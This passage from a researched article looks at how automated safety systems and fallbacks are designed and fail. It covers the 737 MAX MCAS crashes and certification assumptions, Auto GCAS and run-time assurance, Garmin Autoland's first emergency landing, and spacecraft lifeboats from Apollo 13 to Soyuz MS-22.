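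The Ethiopian crew therefore had information that the Lion Air crew had lacked. The flight recorders, which EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) analyses for Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, captured what happened:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:38:44 | Left sensor starts to go wrong and soon reads 74.5°, against about 15° on the right; captain's stick shaker starts |
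| 08:38:56 | Captain tries to engage the autopilot; a disconnect warning sounds |
| 08:39:23 | Autopilot engages, then drops out about half a minute later |
| About 08:40:00 | MCAS acts for nine seconds; stabiliser reaches 2.1 units |
| 08:40:22 | MCAS acts again; ground proximity warning sounds |
| 08:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement, but the stabiliser does not move because the crew have used the cut-out switches |
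| 08:41:46 | Captain asks about the trim; first officer tries the hand wheel and reports that it is not working |
| About 08:43:11 | Two short electric trim inputs show that the motor is on again |
| 08:43:21 | MCAS acts for five seconds; stabiliser moves from 2.3 units to 1.0 |
| 08:43:44 | Recorders stop |

The captain's display was also misleading. When the sensor failed, his airspeed reading dropped from 170 to 156 knots, and the bar that guides a pilot's pitch moved to 10 degrees below the horizon, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

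The crew used the correct switches about 40 seconds after MCAS first acted, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. The switches disconnect the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS, so the stabiliser stayed at about 2.3 units. The FAA's November text mentioned that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before switching it off, but only in a note, not as a step in the procedure.

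After that, the only way to trim was to turn a wheel between the seats, which moves the stabiliser through cables. The wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and as the pilots pull harder on the column, because both increase the load on the stabiliser's mechanism. The runaway stabiliser procedure includes disengaging the automatic throttle, but the engines stayed at about 94 percent, close to their take-off setting. The aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed, and the first officer could not turn the wheel.

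When the crew restored electric power, they got their trim switches back but also reconnected MCAS. A long nose-up input might have saved them, but they made two short ones, and five seconds later MCAS acted for the last time. The crew had been pulling on the column with about 100 pounds of force. When that eased to 78 pounds, the nose dropped from just above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it in 3.5 seconds.

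### The four-second assumption

An aircraft manufacturer has to rate how bad each possible failure would be, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four ratings, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It argued that:

1. a crew would notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column
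2. they could return to level flight with the column or the trim switches alone
3. if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure.

Boeing assumed that crews would respond within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, looked for studies behind the FAA's figures for pilot response times and found none.

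Boeing tested its argument in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would. The NTSB found that these tests did not simulate a failed sensor, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude alerts. The tests showed that a pilot could respond to a moving stabiliser when nothing else was wrong, but not that a crew could notice that movement among several alarms pointing to an airspeed problem. As at Three Mile Island, the instruments drew the crews' attention to the wrong fault.

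Boeing also had evidence that even the simple case was difficult. In an email of 1 November 2012, an engineer described simulator trials of a runaway stabiliser during a tight turn. One test pilot, working closely with his colleague, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. The engineer asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that some pilots would be too slow.

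Two pilots are too few to estimate how long crews typically take, and the turn was more demanding than an ordinary climb. But both were test pilots in a session meant to assess this failure, and one still took more than twice the assumed time. Boeing repeated the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

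A higher rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor because, under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. Separately, an engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly undone a test pilot's trimming, another engineer wrote that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up badly out of trim. Participants in a review meeting two days later decided against a redesign to handle faulty readings, partly because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to the fault. On the accident flights, those reactions added to the confusion.

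Accounts differ on how thoroughly Boeing reconsidered the hazard rating after making MCAS more powerful. The NTSB wrote that pilots had reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left the rating unchanged. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reported that Boeing had failed to repeat its safety assessments. CBS News reported in 2020 that Boeing had acknowledged its assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond were wrong.

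### Could better-trained crews have recovered?

In comments sent to the Ethiopian investigators in 2022, the NTSB argued that the Ethiopian crew would have recovered the aircraft if they had followed the procedures in force. It also objected that the Ethiopian report exaggerated the lack of information, pointing out that Boeing had sent details of MCAS to all MAX operators four months before the crash. French investigators were also dissatisfied with the report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

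Good evidence supports this position. The Denpasar crew landed safely without knowing that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew left the engines at high power, and KNKT listed the Lion Air crew's handling and teamwork among the contributing factors. In that list, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, KNKT added that the same weaknesses had already appeared in training.

Any shortcomings of Lion Air's pilots also count against the design, because they were licensed and flying passengers, and so were among the people Boeing was relying on. If a fallback works only when a skilled crew performs well, its safety rating has to reflect how often crews will fall short. The NTSB wrote in 2019 that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions, and that aircraft systems should limit the consequences of human error.

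A rough calculation shows how reliable crews would have had to be. FAA guidance allows a major failure to happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. Suppose that bad sensors trigger MCAS as often as the major rating allows, and that every crew who responds wrongly crashes. To meet the catastrophic limit:

(1 / 100,000) × (share of crews who fail) ≤ 1 / 1,000,000,000

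At most one crew in 10,000 can be allowed to fail. Three crews met the fault in service, and two of them crashed. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000, the chance of two or more failures in three attempts would be about 3 in 100 million. In its risk analysis after the Lion Air accident, the FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail and estimated about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS.

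Better training is still worthwhile and was part of the eventual fix. But it would have to make crews extremely reliable to compensate for a design in which one damaged sensor can start the emergency. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment, birds or other objects damaged these sensors on American aircraft.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after these changes:

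| | At the time of the accidents | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One per flight | Both; if they differ by more than 5.5°, MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight |
| Activations | Could repeat after each pilot correction | One for each time the angle of attack becomes high |
| Authority | Up to 2.5° each time, with no limit on the total | Never more than pilots can overcome with the column alone |
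| Runaway stabiliser checklist | Cut off the motor, then trim by hand | Relieve the column force with electric trim first, then cut off the motor |
| Training | No simulator session required | Simulator session that includes MCAS faults and trimming by hand |

With two sensors, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it shuts MCAS off. This makes MCAS fail-safe, whereas it used to depend on a quick response from the crew. Losing MCAS matters little, because pilots rarely fly at the high angles of attack that it is for. If both sensors are wrong in the same way, for example because of ice, MCAS might still act when it should not, but the limits on its repetition and authority would let the pilots hold the nose up while they worked out what was happening.

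A bad sensor can still set off false stick shaker warnings and false airspeed alerts. European and Canadian regulators allowed crews to stop a false stick shaker warning by pulling the shaker's circuit breaker.

### What changed in the rules

The FAA had known for years that assumptions about pilots were a weak point. A 2002 study by the agency and the industry found no satisfactory method for estimating how likely crews were to make errors with a given design. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilot response and then require manufacturers to use them. It also asked for aircraft systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts occur at once.

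In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which told the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times and consider the effects of a failure on the whole aircraft. Manufacturers must update these assessments when the design changes and tell the FAA about any system that can operate safety-critical functions without a command from the crew. If these requirements had applied earlier, Boeing would have had to address the ten-second result and the 2016 redesign.

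The FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments in August 2024. Under the accompanying guidance, manufacturers should check that crews will recognise the warnings they rely on and can reasonably be expected to act in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew do the wrong thing or nothing. Manufacturers can still count on pilots as a fallback, but they need better grounds for doing so. The rule governs new designs and does not reopen the certification of aircraft already in service.

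Progress on alerts has been more limited. The 2020 Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Congress exempted the remaining MAX models just as the ban took effect. In return, Boeing must add a further source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, including on MAX aircraft already in service.

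## Automatic rescue in aircraft: Auto GCAS and Garmin Autoland

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) and Garmin Autoland take control from a pilot who is about to crash or can no longer fly, whereas Boeing relied on pilots to rescue the 737 MAX from its automation. Auto GCAS pulls a fighter jet out of a dive in the last seconds before it would hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. Garmin Autoland flies a light aircraft or small business jet to an airport and lands it. Engineers had to decide in advance when each system could override the pilot.

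### Pulling up at the last safe moment

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft then dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up. The instructor, flying nearby, ordered the student three times to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

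Warnings work only if the pilot can respond to them. Fighter pilots often fly working aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (DVIDS, the US military's media service, 2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) cites a US defence study from 2005–06, which found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems.

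Auto GCAS repeats the following steps throughout a flight:

1. It uses the navigation system to place the aircraft on a digital terrain map.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now, allowing for its weight, load and available thrust.
3. It collects the heights on the map around that path and keeps the highest point in each band of distance, which gives a side view of the terrain.
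4. It compares the predicted path with that side view.
5. If the recovery would only just clear the terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

The second step matters most. Auto GCAS checks whether the aircraft could still escape, and does nothing while it can. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so a system that reacted to every dive would be useless.

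Engineers ran flight tests in 1997 to find out how early a recovery could start without annoying pilots. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accepted a recovery if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could clear the ground. Engineers call this interval the *nuisance budget*. It has to cover every error in the map, the sensors and the predicted path.

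A simplified example shows how tight the budget is. An aircraft dives towards flat ground at 200 metres a second, about 390 knots. It needs one second to react and level its wings, and then pulls up at 5 g. One g only offsets gravity, so about 4 g, or 39.2 m/s², bends the path upwards. The aircraft follows an arc with a radius of 200² / 39.2, or about 1,020 metres. The designers add a margin of 50 metres for errors:

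switching height = descent rate × 1 second + 1,020 m × (1 − cos(dive angle)) + 50 m

| Dive angle | Descent rate (m/s) | Height lost in the first second (m) | Height lost in the pull-up (m) | Lowest height for a recovery (m) | Switching height (m) | Margin in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 35 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 30° | 100 | 100 | 137 | 237 | 287 | 0.5 |
| 60° | 173 | 173 | 510 | 683 | 733 | 0.3 |

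A system that always acted at 300 metres would interrupt the shallow dive seven seconds too early and fail to save the aircraft in the steep one. Skoog, the project's manager at NASA, therefore argued in the slides *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (2009) that time is a better measure than distance.

In the shallow dive, the 50-metre margin uses almost all of the 1.5 seconds available. If the map were accurate only to within 100 metres, the designers would need a margin of nearly three seconds. The system would then either pull up too early for the pilots or sometimes pull up too late.

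### Why collision avoidance comes last

The engineers had already ranked the requirements that would decide such a choice. Skoog lists them in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: take control only with reasonable certainty that this will not make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last among Auto GCAS's priorities because pilots can switch the system off, and it then protects nobody. Suppose a cautious version would prevent 90 percent of ground collisions and stays on all the time. A more sensitive version would prevent 98 percent if left on, but it triggers so many false recoveries that pilots switch it off for half their flying time. If crashes are spread evenly over all flying time, the sensitive version prevents only 49 percent.

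The first requirement also applies when the data are bad. The software checks its inputs and calculations at several stages to avoid manoeuvring on wrong information. MCAS had no comparable protection, and one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down. Auto GCAS's checks mean it may do nothing when a pilot needs it, but the pilot is then no worse off than in an aircraft without it.

Evidence from pilots supports the ranking, though not completely. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended above all on how well the system avoided false alarms. But test pilots know far more about a new system than squadron pilots do. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises a study of about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018. In the first year, trust was moderate at best, pilots knew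 little about the system, and some units flew with it off. By the third year, trust was very high, and nearly everyone knew about the student's rescue from a cockpit video that Lyons called "kind of legendary".

Pilots therefore seem to have tolerated the system because it avoided false alarms, and decided it was worth having because of the rescues. The study cannot separate the two effects, because pilots were also getting better training and more experience with the system. Survey responses also fell from 142 in the first year to 77 in the third.

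Pilots could also trust Auto GCAS too much. The system shows two arrowheads on the pilot's display that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. Pilots liked the arrowheads because they made the system predictable, but Lyons and colleagues warned that a pilot could use them to fly closer to the ground than before.

The engineers also had to decide whether a pilot could override a recovery. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the test team at first let pilots do so at any time, but tests showed that even a slight push on the stick in the wrong direction could send the aircraft below its minimum altitude. A disoriented pilot is the most likely to push the wrong way. The system in service does have an override, according to Defence Blog. Most of the test pilots whom Niedober and colleagues cite were comfortable with a computer that does the whole job and then tells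 the pilot what it did, which is the "auto" arrangement in HAT Lab's list.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, Auto GCAS has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. By applying the design to past accidents, the laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. Confirming that estimate would require counting the crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the rescues. Some rescues are also easier to establish than others, since an unconscious pilot would have crashed, while a distracted one might have looked up in time.

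The evidence for Auto GCAS from before it entered service is unusually good. By 2009 a modified F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight with over 40 evaluation pilots. The final tests at first left the crew at least four seconds to take over if the automatic recovery did not start, then reduced this margin in steps to 1.5 seconds.

### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS uses run-time assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a trusted backup when a switching rule requires it. The *primary controller*, which operates the system under normal conditions, is the pilot in the F-16, but in other systems it can be an autopilot or a neural network.

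The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex* architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software without endangering the system it ran. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes Simplex as pairing a high-performance controller with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety is threatened. Other designs keep the primary controller running and change its command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe.

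The guarantee depends on a distinction between two sets of states. A state is *allowed* if it breaks no safety rule at present. It is *safe* only if the controller can keep the system within the allowed states from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is allowed, but no driver could prevent the crash. With good brakes a car at that speed needs about 125 metres to stop, so it leaves the safe set 125 metres from the wall, when nothing has visibly gone wrong. If x(t) is the state at time t and S is the set of safe states, the requirement is:

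if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for every later time t

A monitor that switches to the backup before the system leaves S meets this requirement whatever the primary controller does. Engineers therefore have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are simpler than the primary controller. They can replace the primary controller without repeating that work. This makes the approach attractive for machine-learned controllers, which engineers often cannot verify. Hobbs and colleagues add that the approach increases confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

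ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the idea into a standard practice, F3269, in 2017. It covered unmanned aircraft that contain functions too complex to certify in the usual way, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. A manufacturer can follow it to argue that a monitor and backup limit the harm such a function could do.

The guarantee is only as good as the information and assumptions behind it, and it can fail in several ways:

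- **Wrong map.** If a hill in the example above is 60 metres higher than the map shows, it uses up the 50-metre margin and the aircraft hits it. The monitor works exactly as intended and gives no sign of trouble.
- **Faulty sensor.** A wrong position puts the aircraft over the wrong terrain. Auto GCAS checks its data for this, but a plausible error can pass the checks.
- **Wrong model.** The predicted recovery assumes a certain weight, thrust and response. A damaged aircraft may need more height than the calculation allows.
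- **No safe recovery left.** The guarantee applies only to a system that starts in a safe state. If a pilot switches Auto GCAS on in a steep dive at 600 metres, the table shows that a 5 g pull-up is already too late.

A backup can also keep a vehicle safe for the moment but leave it unable to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* argues that most work on the subject concentrates on immediate dangers such as collisions. It tests instead whether a vehicle could still reach its checkpoints with its remaining resources. Auto GCAS has this limit too. It recovers an aircraft from a dive, but if the pilot never regains consciousness, the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel.

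### How Autoland works

On 25 October 1999, a Learjet lost cabin pressure over the United States and flew on for nearly four hours with its pilots unresponsive. It crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the accident directly inspired Autoland. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, received the first certification for the system in 2020.

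Britain's Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) and the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explain the sequence to controllers and other pilots:

1. **Activation.** Anyone on board can press a marked button. Autoland also starts by itself after erratic flying or a long period without any action by the pilot. If the cabin loses pressure, a separate function called Emergency Descent Mode first takes the aircraft down, by default to 15,000 feet. Autoland follows if the pilot does not respond.
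2. **Time to cancel.** The pilot has up to ten seconds to cancel after a button press and two minutes after an automatic start. Pressing the autopilot disconnect button cancels Autoland at any later point too.
3. **Distress call.** The system sets the transponder, which identifies the aircraft on radar, to the emergency code 7700. It then broadcasts a Mayday call and usually flies straight for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other aircraft.
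4. **Choice of airport.** It searches within 200 nautical miles, or less if fuel is short, and ranks airports by factors such as weather, wind and runway length. It needs an airport with a published satellite-navigation approach, and is unlikely to pick a very busy one.
5. **Further calls.** It announces the aircraft's registration, the words "pilot incapacitation", the chosen runway and the minutes until landing. Within 12 nautical miles of the airport it repeats its calls every 90 seconds on the airport's own frequency.
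6. **Landing.** It follows the approach by satellite navigation, uses a radio altimeter to time the final raising of the nose, and brakes to a stop. On some aircraft it then shuts down the engines, and the aircraft stays on the runway.

Autoland cannot detect other aircraft, does not respond to collision alerts and does not follow controllers' instructions. It will not abandon a landing if the runway is blocked, so it relies on controllers to clear the airspace and runway ahead of it. Older versions of the software can select a closed runway. If the satellite signal fails, the aircraft flies straight until the signal returns.

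Airliners have been able to land themselves in fog for decades, but they need duplicate or triplicate equipment and suitable ground installations. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that those requirements would have kept Autoland out of small aircraft. Garmin argued for lower standards because the system would take over only in a "post-catastrophic" event, when the people on board would otherwise probably die. American and European regulators broadly agreed. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has disclosed which standards the regulators relaxed.

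The argument is sound as long as nobody on board can fly. If Autoland failed in one landing out of 100, a made-up figure, it would still greatly improve the chances of passengers whose only pilot had collapsed. The same failure rate would be terrible for an aircraft with an able pilot, such as an airliner.

### The landing on 20 December 2025

The first emergency use was in an aircraft with able pilots. A King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, was flying from Aspen with two pilots and no passengers when its cabin lost pressure. It landed under Autoland's control at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, gave the fullest account in a statement that King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes at length. Independent evidence supports only parts of it:

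| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The aircraft left Aspen at 13:43 and landed a little over 30 minutes later | Flight-tracking data |
| Automated calls reported pilot incapacitation and announced a landing on runway 30 right | Recording of the tower frequency |
| A pilot reported the loss of pressure by radio | Another pilot in the area, who heard the call |
| Pressure failed suddenly as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet | Operator |
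| Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland started automatically | Operator; Garmin later said that the system performed as expected |
| Both pilots put on oxygen masks at once, chose to leave the system on and were ready to take over | Operator |

AIN reported that the aircraft flew home to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, an altitude at which a crew does not need cabin pressure. This adds slight support for an unrepaired fault but does not prove one.

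AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that both American agencies were looking into the event. The FAA told The Air Current that it was investigating, but the NTSB said only that it was collecting information to see whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. The NTSB's statement is reproduced in *La prima volta dell'Autoland*, an Italian forum thread on Aviazione Civile. Neither agency appears to have published findings by October 2026, so the cause of the pressure loss is still not publicly known.

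The automated calls misled people on the ground. Autoland says "pilot incapacitation" whenever it announces a destination, regardless of who is on board or their condition. The Civil Aviation Authority advises controllers to assume a medical emergency. At Rocky Mountain, the tower controller believed the King Air had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* and Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology* both reported that a pilot had been incapacitated, and AVweb later published an update.

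The crew had trouble correcting this mistaken impression. One of them radioed that they could speak only on the emergency frequency, and another pilot replied that the system would not let them switch without cancelling Autoland. Garmin had designed the radio controls for frightened passengers, and Straub acknowledged that the company had given less thought to what a conscious pilot would want.

### Should the pilots have taken back control?

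The operator defended the decision by pointing out that the aircraft was in cloud over mountains, that ice was forming on it, and that nobody knew why the aircraft had lost pressure. It also called the system "binary", meaning that the pilots had to accept all of it or none, and cited the rule that lets a pilot in command deviate from the flight rules in an emergency.

The risk of oxygen deprivation supports the operator's case more strongly than its statement does. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, and people affected by it often feel fine. A crew that has lost cabin pressure relies on masks they may never have used in a real emergency, and they may not notice if one fails. Leaving a working automatic system on during the descent protects the flight if that happens.

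The approved flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies that result from pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that partly incapacitated pilots may use it, but also that pilots may not use it "unless there is an emergency", a looser condition than the manual's. King Air Magazine described it as a tool for other emergencies as well. The regulators' position is therefore not entirely clear, but the pilot's emergency authority probably covers the decision to use Autoland anyway.

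The decision may not have been the safest one. The crew could have cancelled Autoland and gone back to the ordinary autopilot, without having to fly by hand, and regained their radios. They could still have pressed the Autoland button if one of them had felt unwell. If the system followed the published sequence, they could also have stopped Autoland from starting after the emergency descent. At one point the automated voice announced that the aircraft was two miles from the airport and 19 minutes from landing.

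At the made-up failure rate from above, Autoland fails in one landing out of 100. If a fit crew in those conditions would have had a serious accident one time in 1,000, handing over the whole flight is ten times as risky as flying it. But the crew were watching, and if they would catch and correct nine failures out of ten, the risk falls to one in 1,000, the same as flying it themselves. The result depends mostly on how well the pilots could supervise.

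The evidence for their decision is weakest on this point. A crew can correct a failure only if they know what the system will not do. According to The Air Current, the manual supplement omits the fact that Autoland will not abandon a landing, and it was unclear whether any operator had formal training or procedures for pilots who monitor it. Bainbridge's objection applies here in a new form, because the person waiting to take over was supervising a system not designed to be supervised.

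None of this makes the pilots' decision to stay with Autoland unreasonable. According to the operator, they faced a fault of unknown cause in bad conditions, and the system was working. They had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its article, so nobody outside the company and the agencies knew what they had considered. The case for staying with Autoland was strongest during the descent and weakened once they were lower, breathing normally and within reach of the airport.

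Small design changes would help in a similar case. The radio call could describe an automatic emergency landing without announcing an unconfirmed medical condition. A conscious pilot could be able to talk to the tower while the system flies. Garmin told The Air Current that it would learn from the people involved in each activation where to improve the system, and the FAA said it might update training and procedures.

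Pilots may come to accept the practice anyway. The Air Current compares Autoland with the whole-aircraft parachute that Cirrus, a maker of light aircraft, introduced in 1998. Pilots at first criticised colleagues who used the parachute when they might have landed normally. Its use is now routine, and Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives. But a parachute gives the pilot much less to supervise than Autoland does, because nobody can take back control once it has opened.

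The number of aircraft equipped with Garmin Autoland grew from about 800 in mid-2024 to more than 2,500 in October 2026, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one real emergency activation. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) says the system proved itself in that event, but one success is weak evidence of reliability, because even a system that failed in half of its landings would have a 50% chance of succeeding the first time. The evidence for Autoland still comes mainly from Garmin's test flights, and no aircraft has yet used it in an emergency with nobody on board able to fly.

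## Lifeboats in space, from Apollo 13 to Shenzhou-20

Auto GCAS and Autoland work only if the aircraft can still fly. When a vehicle can no longer keep the people inside it alive, they need somewhere else to go. Ships faced this problem long before spacecraft did. The *Titanic* sank in April 1912 with about 2,200 people aboard and lifeboat places for 1,178. It met the British rules, which based the number of boats on tonnage but did not require more for ships above 10,000 tons. The *Titanic* measured more than 46,000. In 1914 an international conference in London adopted the first convention on the safety of life at sea, which required places for everyone on board. The First World War kept it from taking full effect, but later versions repeated the requirement.

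More lifeboat places alone would not have saved everyone on the *Titanic*. About an hour after the collision, the crew lowered the first boat with 28 people in it, though it was built for 65. Some 700 people survived, far fewer than the boats could have held. Three years later the liner *Lusitania* had enough boats for everyone, but it sank 18 minutes after a torpedo hit it and leaned so far to one side that the crew managed to launch only six of its 48 boats. About 1,200 people died.

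A lifeboat therefore has to pass five tests:

1. **Independence:** could whatever disables the ship also disable the lifeboat?
2. **Capacity:** does it hold everyone, for as long as they may need it?
3. **Readiness:** does it work today, and how long does it take to start?
4. **Reachability:** can everyone get into it within the time available?
5. **Rehearsal:** has anyone practised using it?

### Apollo 13

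On the evening of 13 April 1970, Houston time, Apollo 13 was about 330,000 km from Earth and heading for the Moon when one of its oxygen tanks exploded. The three astronauts lived in the command module, the only part of the spacecraft that could survive re-entry. The service module behind it supplied oxygen and electricity. The lunar module, a lander for two people, was attached to the front.

The service module had two oxygen tanks and three fuel cells, which made electricity from oxygen and hydrogen. The second tank was not a reliable backup because it sat close to the first, and the explosion left it leaking. Without oxygen, all three fuel cells would stop. The crew moved into the lunar module when the last cell had about 15 minutes left.

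The lunar module was an independent fallback because it had its own oxygen, batteries, water, guidance and engines. But its makers had designed it to keep two people alive for about two days, and three people now needed it for about 84 hours.

| Supply | Amount in the lunar module | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | Enough to refill the cabin after moonwalks | None | More than half left |
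| Electricity | 2,181 ampere-hours | About 36 hours' worth at the normal 60 amperes | Crew cut the current to about 12 amperes; about 20 percent left |
| Water | About 153 kg, mostly for cooling electronics | Early estimate showed it running out five hours before re-entry | About 13 kg left |
| Carbon dioxide filters | About 96 person-hours (two people, two days) | Three people for 84 hours need about 250 | Crew adapted filters from the command module |

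The lunar module cooled its electronics by letting water evaporate into space, so every device the crew switched off saved water as well as power. The astronauts cut their water intake to about a fifth of normal, and the cabin temperature fell to around 3 °C. Controllers also knew that Apollo 11's abandoned lunar module had kept working for seven or eight hours after its cooling water ran out.

The command module had plenty of spare carbon dioxide filters, but they were square and didn't fit the lunar module's round openings. Engineers in Houston designed an adapter from items on board, including plastic bags, cardboard, tape and spacesuit hoses, and tested it on the ground before reading the instructions to the crew. Carbon dioxide had been building up for about a day and a half, and it dropped sharply once the adapter was running.

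The lunar module had no heat shield, so the crew still had to restart the command module for the last few hours. No crew had ever restarted one in flight after a complete shutdown, and this one had been cold and damp for more than three days. It had to get through re-entry on three batteries of 40 ampere-hours each, one of which the crew had partly drained just after the explosion. They recharged that battery from the lunar module, through cables that normally carried power the other way. Controllers wrote the power-up procedure in about three days instead of the usual three months. Ken Mattingly, an astronaut who had lost his place on the flight after exposure to German measles, tested it in a simulator.

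That last step came from a failure in training. About a year before, instructors preparing controllers for Apollo 10 had simulated the loss of the fuel cells near the Moon. The controllers tried to use the lunar module as a lifeboat, could not power it up in time, and lost the simulated crew. Some colleagues thought the scenario unrealistic, but a small group spent the following months working out lifeboat procedures, including how to send power backwards through the cables. Apollo 9's crew had also fired the lunar module's engine while it was attached to the rest of the spacecraft, as Apollo 13's crew had to do to get home.

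In the first few hours of the Apollo 13 emergency, controllers had no time to invent anything and relied on earlier work. The filter adapter and the restart procedure, improvisations of the kind that popular accounts stress, deserve their fame, but controllers had more than a day for the first and three days for the second. The mission rules also already let the flight director take any action needed for the crew's safety without first consulting NASA's management.

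The timing was lucky because the explosion came on the outward journey, when the lunar module was still attached and fully stocked. On the way home, the crew would already have discarded it. Jim Lovell, who commanded Apollo 13, had flown round the Moon in December 1968 on Apollo 8, which carried no lunar module. The same explosion on that flight would have killed him.

### Soyuz MS-22

Space station crews have a simpler arrangement. The capsule that brought them up stays docked as their way home, so the number of seats in the docked capsules limits how many people can live aboard. NASA cancelled a dedicated seven-seat lifeboat for the International Space Station (ISS) in 2002, and the station's long-term crew did not grow from three to six until 2009, when a second Soyuz capsule could stay docked.

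Since 2022, three docked capsules have become unfit for a normal return:

| | Soyuz MS-22 | Starliner | Shenzhou-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Coolant leak, 15 December 2022 | Thruster failures, 6 June 2024 | Cracked window, found about 5 November 2025 |
| Who decided | Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, in consultation with NASA | NASA, against Boeing's vote | China Manned Space Agency |
| Interim plan | Two cosmonauts keep the Soyuz; the American moves to a Dragon capsule | Starliner for emergencies, then makeshift places in a Dragon | Last resort: the damaged capsule |
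| Replacement docked | 26 February 2023 | 29 September 2024 | 25 November 2025 |
| Days without a normal way home | 73 | 23, after Starliner left | 11, for the crew who stayed |

Soyuz MS-22 had brought Sergey Prokopyev, Dmitry Petelin and the American Frank Rubio to the ISS. Without coolant, heat from the electronics and the crew's bodies would build up in the small cabin, and engineers feared the temperature might reach about 40 °C with three people on board. The capsule could no longer safely hold all three. In mid-January 2023, a month after the leak, the crew moved Rubio's moulded seat liner into a SpaceX Dragon capsule that already served four others. This gave him a way to evacuate and reduced the heat the two cosmonauts would face in the Soyuz.

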